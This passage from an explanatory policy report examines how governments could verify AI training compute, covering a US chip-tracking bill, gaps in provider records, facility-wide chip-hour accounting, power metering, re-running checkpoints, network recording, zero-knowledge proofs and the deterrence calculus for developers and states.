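In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, disagrees and says that Nvidia's staff privately admitted they could meet the requirements but never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) also reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

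The technical evidence is stronger than Foster's account. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that researchers have also demonstrated delay checks on H100s. The B200 and H100 demonstrations suggest that the basic method works, but they do not show how well it would work on tens of thousands of chips whose owners want to cheat.

Critics also doubt the schedule. Transformer reports that the bill would take effect 180 days after becoming law, while major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. IAPS estimates that implementation could take as little as six months, because the chips already contain the necessary keys.

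IAPS first thought that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so the cost could be lower. Even the highest figure is about 5% of the $250 million assumed for the training run in the earlier example.

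Another objection is that tracking would make the chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could make systems that depend on these chips vulnerable to attack. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text cannot be read to require a kill switch or a feature that disables chips outside an approved area. This addresses fears of a remote shutdown, but not the risk of ordinary software flaws like the one in Nvidia's container software.

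Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. IAPS stresses that its method would not allow invasive monitoring without the owner's participation. The owner would prove the chip's approximate location by letting it answer, but the answer would still go to a server run or approved by a rival government. China would probably not accept an organisation certified by BIS, so a treaty would need landmark servers that both sides trust.

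Nvidia worries about losing foreign customers, and tracking could push some of them towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. But in June 2026 some companies in the industry signed a letter that supported the bill and disputed the expected loss of sales, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters argue that the government could approve more exports to countries such as Malaysia if it could check that the chips stayed there. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds may soon show how customers react.

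Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without its context. The second point also applies to compute records. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access, because customers can get around export controls by renting restricted chips in a third country. A GPU in Singapore would take the same time to reply to a landmark whether its customer was in Singapore, California or Beijing.

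## Showing that no computing was left out

Assumption 7 is that a compute record covers all the relevant machines. Even an accurate record from one provider can show only the minimum amount of computing the developer did, because the provider does not know what the developer used elsewhere. Showing that the developer stayed below a threshold requires accounting for every other place where it could have trained a model.

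*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this task in two. The verifier must check that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A developer could also hide a little computing in both known and undeclared data centres, so the verifier must account for the combined amount.

### Where computing can go missing

The simplest gap arises when a developer uses more than one provider. If three providers each record 3.4 × 10^25 operations for the same developer, every record is far below the American threshold, but the total, 1.02 × 10^26, exceeds it. This can happen without dishonesty, because a developer may use one provider for the original run and others for the later training that California's law adds to the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider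 can spread its work across several providers or countries.

A developer's own data centre is a second gap, because no outside provider keeps a record of it. Chips that no authority has registered are a third. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach buyers directly, through server makers, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the paperwork for every chip through this network.

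For the first gap, Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Providers would also report each customer's total operations twice a year and check that the customer's jobs account for the chip-hours billed. The proposal is meant for export controls, but a regulator could use the reports to add up a developer's computing. That would also require providers to link the accounts of a developer's subsidiaries. Reporting twice a year may be too infrequent, because a 90-day run could start and finish between two reports.

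Reporting the rate of computing as well as the total would give an earlier warning. A provider knows on the first day how many chips a customer has, while the total may cross the threshold only in the last week. Avellar and Grunewald note that totals suit thresholds for training runs, while rates suit limits on how much capacity a provider may supply. A developer can divide a rate among providers as easily as a total, so someone would have to add up the rates across providers too.

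A chip registry would help with all three gaps by recording who owns each chip and where it is. The verifier could compare these records with what developers and providers declare. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make the chips and partly because several small sites can train one model together. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, but chips already sold would be harder to trace.

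A registry would have to be very nearly complete. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The 38,000 chips in the earlier example are about 2% of that, so a registry that covered 98% of one year's shipments could still miss enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations.

Inspectors can check the registry against the machines, but matching labels and serial numbers may not be enough. The American indictment in the Super Micro smuggling case alleges that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers with copied labels and serial numbers, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works. They also suggest asking buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which a buyer that had secretly resold them could not do. They rate this as highly effective, but no export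 authority uses it yet.

### Making a data centre's hours add up

Once the verifier knows which data centres exist, it can ask what all their chips were doing. In facility-wide accounting, declared jobs and idle time must add up to nearly all the chip-hours a data centre had available. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If declared jobs and idle time account for 95% of them, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained.

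The table converts this remainder into operations on H100s, using the usual peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit.

| Number format and utilization | Operations in 3.6 million chip-hours | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 34% | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% | 4% |
| 8-bit, 34% | 8.7 × 10^24 | 87% | 9% |
| 16-bit, 100% (a ceiling) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 128% | 13% |
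| 8-bit, 100% (a ceiling) | 2.6 × 10^25 | 256% | 26% |

A 5% gap for one month is therefore too small to hide a run at the American threshold, and probably too small to hide one at the EU threshold. But gaps add up over time and across data centres. In 16-bit arithmetic at 34% utilization, the same data centre would have 1.3 × 10^25 unexplained operations after three months, and two such data centres would together reach 10^26 in just under a year. So the verifier has to set the permitted gap for all of a developer's sites together, and for as long as a training run might last.

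If the data centre has several tenants, the verifier must account for all of them, because the unexplained hours could belong to any tenant. Tenant isolation does not help the verifier find a job that the provider left out.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips. In the first, an electricity meter on each server shows how many hours its chips were active, and the verifier calculates how many hours the declared jobs should have taken:

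chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × expected utilization)

Suppose the developer in the example declares 8.3 × 10^25 operations. At an expected utilization of 34%, they account for about 68 million chip-hours. If the verifier expects 40% from a competent developer, they account for only 58 million, and an honest developer seems to be hiding 19% of its capacity. If the verifier expects too low a utilization, a dishonest developer can hide work. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilization that developers achieve, and helping honest companies to reach it.

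The second way is to estimate the operations from power use, and the third is to check that each job's pattern of power use looks as expected. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examine how far a power meter can help if the operator is trying to deceive the verifier. The energy a machine uses has three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

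The meter measures only total energy. The operator controls the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, which all affect the energy per operation, so the same total could come from very different amounts of work. Kimpson and colleagues took measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older data centre GPU. In the worst case, the meter alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire capacity in the declared format, because the hidden work might use a faster format.

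Under the strictest conditions, which let the verifier re-run the declared work, the limit fell to about 6% of peak capacity. Real jobs use well under half of peak capacity, so this limit is looser than the 5% of chip-hours in the example. It also holds only if the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm.

### Re-running samples of the work

A verifier can test whether a declared job is real by repeating parts of it. In 2023, Shavit proposed checking large training runs this way, following a 2021 method called proof-of-learning. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them with the declared code and data, and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the later checkpoint.

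A few random checks go a long way. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the records are false, checking 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether there are thousands of records or billions. This assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

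Re-running recorded jobs cannot reveal a job that is missing from the records, so the verifier also needs to account for chip-hours across the whole facility. Re-running is still necessary, because otherwise a developer could invent jobs to explain its chip-hours. According to Scher and Thiergart, the verifier is trying to establish that the chip-hours left after subtracting all confirmed work are too few for a violation.

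The developer has to hand over its code, data and checkpoints, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a small *trusted cluster*, where the verifier supplies and secures the machines and the developer controls what information leaves. Scher and Thiergart consider such shared infrastructure difficult to achieve. The computing would be cheap by comparison. Repeating 1% of the $250 million run in the earlier example would cost about $2.5 million.

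Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same result, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. A developer might also fabricate records that pass the test. Baker and colleagues list about a dozen further checks against this, such as requiring a random order for the training data. That requirement doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data as it learns.

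### Limiting the links between chips

If a data centre is supposed to run only finished models, the verifier can make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections can easily carry text, but not the weight updates that chips exchange in training.

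Suppose the outside connection carries 100 million bits per second. At 32 bits per token, it can carry about 3 million tokens per second, but one exchange of updates for the earlier example's 100-billion-weight model would take almost four and a half hours. A group of 128 H100s working alone at 34% utilization would need more than seven years to perform 10^25 operations.

This check requires no access to the developer's code, and Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing technology. But the verifier must be able to inspect the cables and monitor the chips. If the provider enforced the limit only through its switch settings, it could remove the limit, and the verifier would again have to rely on the provider's promise of isolation. The limit is also useless for the clusters that train frontier models, which need fast connections throughout. Methods that let distant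 chips train together with less communication would weaken it further.

### Watching the network

A verifier can record traffic instead of restricting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world to hash and timestamp all traffic. The verifier keeps the hashes, which reveal nothing about the content. If the verifier later asks about a particular period, the operator has to show that its declared jobs produced exactly the traffic recorded then. Undeclared computing at other sites is expressly outside the proposal's scope.

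Devices inside the data centre would capture more, but the verifier could keep only samples of the data. Baker and colleagues put the traffic at the server level at around 100 gigabytes per second for each device. One device on each of the 4,750 servers in the earlier example would bring the total to about 475 terabytes per second. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

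Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that combines network recording with re-running. The working draft, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant for an agreement between rival states. The recording devices send the verifier only hashes. The verifier picks some at random, and the operator takes the original data for those hashes into a sealed room in its own data centre. Three separate computer systems there repeat the work, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result leaves the room unless all three systems produce the same one.

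Neither side has to trust the other's chips, and both need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that send the same light signal to two receivers. The recording devices could be FPGAs with fixed circuits and no software, which would avoid the main weakness of shared FPGAs.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to use parts already on sale. The full system does not exist yet. One missing piece is a hard-wired FPGA filter to remove messages hidden in the format or timing of network traffic. Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts would point out its mistakes.

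The system also needs an unusual kind of isolation, in which the entire cluster can communicate with the outside world only through the monitored links. Cankaya thinks it unrealistic to block every hidden channel completely and aims to keep leakage below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out the model in the example would take about 50 years, so a barrier that leaked this slowly would still prevent the operator from smuggling out a large model it had trained in secret.

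The verifier could optionally fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room for a hidden job. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of evidence, so that one failure does not defeat the whole effort. The layers are security features in the chips, network recorders, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. Each is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself once fully developed.

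The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, and unlike equipment in known data centres, they can also reveal a hidden one. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, not counting those who build and maintain the data centres. But a company could restrict a secret project to a few loyal employees. Baker and colleagues also warn that there will be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more of the work.

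Employees can help a verifier find computing that measurements missed. An engineer may know that a second cluster exists without knowing how many operations it performed. If the engineer reports it, the verifier could send inspectors to the site and include the cluster in the accounting.

### Proving the total without revealing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations while keeping the model, the data and the code secret. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that existing methods would multiply the work of training by about 500,000.

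In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that a different design would reduce the training overhead to between 2% and 10%. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its training plan, its data and the initial weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while recorders on the network hash the traffic between servers. The auditor picks steps at random, and the developer has to prove that each one follows from the plan and matches both sets of hashes from training.

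The auditor saves work by checking only samples of the calculations. If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the auditor will almost certainly notice after checking 4,605 of them. Most of the remaining overhead comes from making the GPUs produce exactly the same result every time, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on eight H100s.

The design would also count operations, which the signed reports from today's chips do not:

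new total = previous total + operations in this step

Every proof includes the new total and shows that it is still below a limit the developer fixed in advance. A verifier would receive the legally relevant number without having to estimate utilization.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable prototype would take about 36 months. Of the 13 open problems they list, the riskiest is proving the step in which a model learns from its errors. Nobody has done this in zero knowledge for a model with even a million parameters. The team's design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Many frontier models depend on at least one of these.

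Even a perfect proof would cover only the run that the developer chose to prove, so it could not rule out a second run in another building.

| Check | What the verifier needs | What it learns | Main cost | Readiness | What has to be isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | Code, data, checkpoints and a trusted cluster | Whether declared jobs are real | Building the trusted cluster | Small experiments | The trusted cluster |
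| Limiting links | Access to cables and switches | That the chips cannot easily join a large training run | The chips are no longer useful for large training runs | Minor changes to existing technology | Each group of chips from the others |
| Recording and re-running (Cankaya) | Recorders on all outside links and a sealed room | Whether traffic matches declared jobs | Target below 10% of the hardware's cost | Design only | The whole cluster from the outside world |
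| Whistleblowers and interviews | Contact with staff | Leads, including on hidden sites | Low | Could start soon | Nothing |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Published hashes and network recorders | That a run followed its plan and stayed below a limit | 2% to 10% of training cost | Prototype around mid-2029 | Traffic between servers must pass the recorders |

### How much proof is enough

Researchers disagree about how much proof a verifier needs that no computing was left out. Provider records would be a reasonable basis for domestic regulation if, as Heim and colleagues judged, they are enough to estimate the size of a large run. Avellar and Grunewald think an export-control check can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. They rate audits of providers' records as moderately effective, but do not suggest that the records are complete.

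Baker and colleagues start from a harder case, in which a government coordinates the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user to deceive another state. Provider records are then very weak evidence, because everyone who could contradict them is part of the deception. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that an international agreement cannot depend on trust in one company's chips. Cankaya argues that even a correct total of computing would not be enough, because it gives little indication of whether a state is secretly developing or using AI in ways that an agreement forbids.

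Much of this disagreement is about who might cheat and what they would gain. Cankaya uses a rule from computer security, according to which cheating does not pay if:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

A developer that hides a training run from its own regulator mainly avoids paperwork, audits and delay. In the EU, a company with yearly turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million. Even a one in ten chance of being caught would mean an expected loss of $60 million, which is probably more than compliance would cost. The regulator can also demand documents and question employees. Provider records, together with checks on customers' identities, may well be good enough in this case.

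A state that secretly trains a more capable model might gain a lasting advantage over a rival, and no court could fine it. To deter it, the chance of being caught would have to be much higher, so the verifier would need evidence that does not depend on the operator. Most of the technology for this is not ready, but Scher and Thiergart note that physical access to data centres can often substitute for that technology.

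When developers own their data centres, a domestic regulator could use some of the international methods, such as a chip registry and facility-wide accounting, without assuming that the chip maker is also lying.

Both kinds of verifier will find discrepancies with innocent causes. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if every technical fault counted as a violation, but that a cheater could excuse anything if faults never counted. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and, if necessary, a temporary shutdown of the cluster. They would also require providers to report violations by their customers. A verifier that found a large hidden run the provider had not reported would then have reason to suspect the provider as well as the developer.
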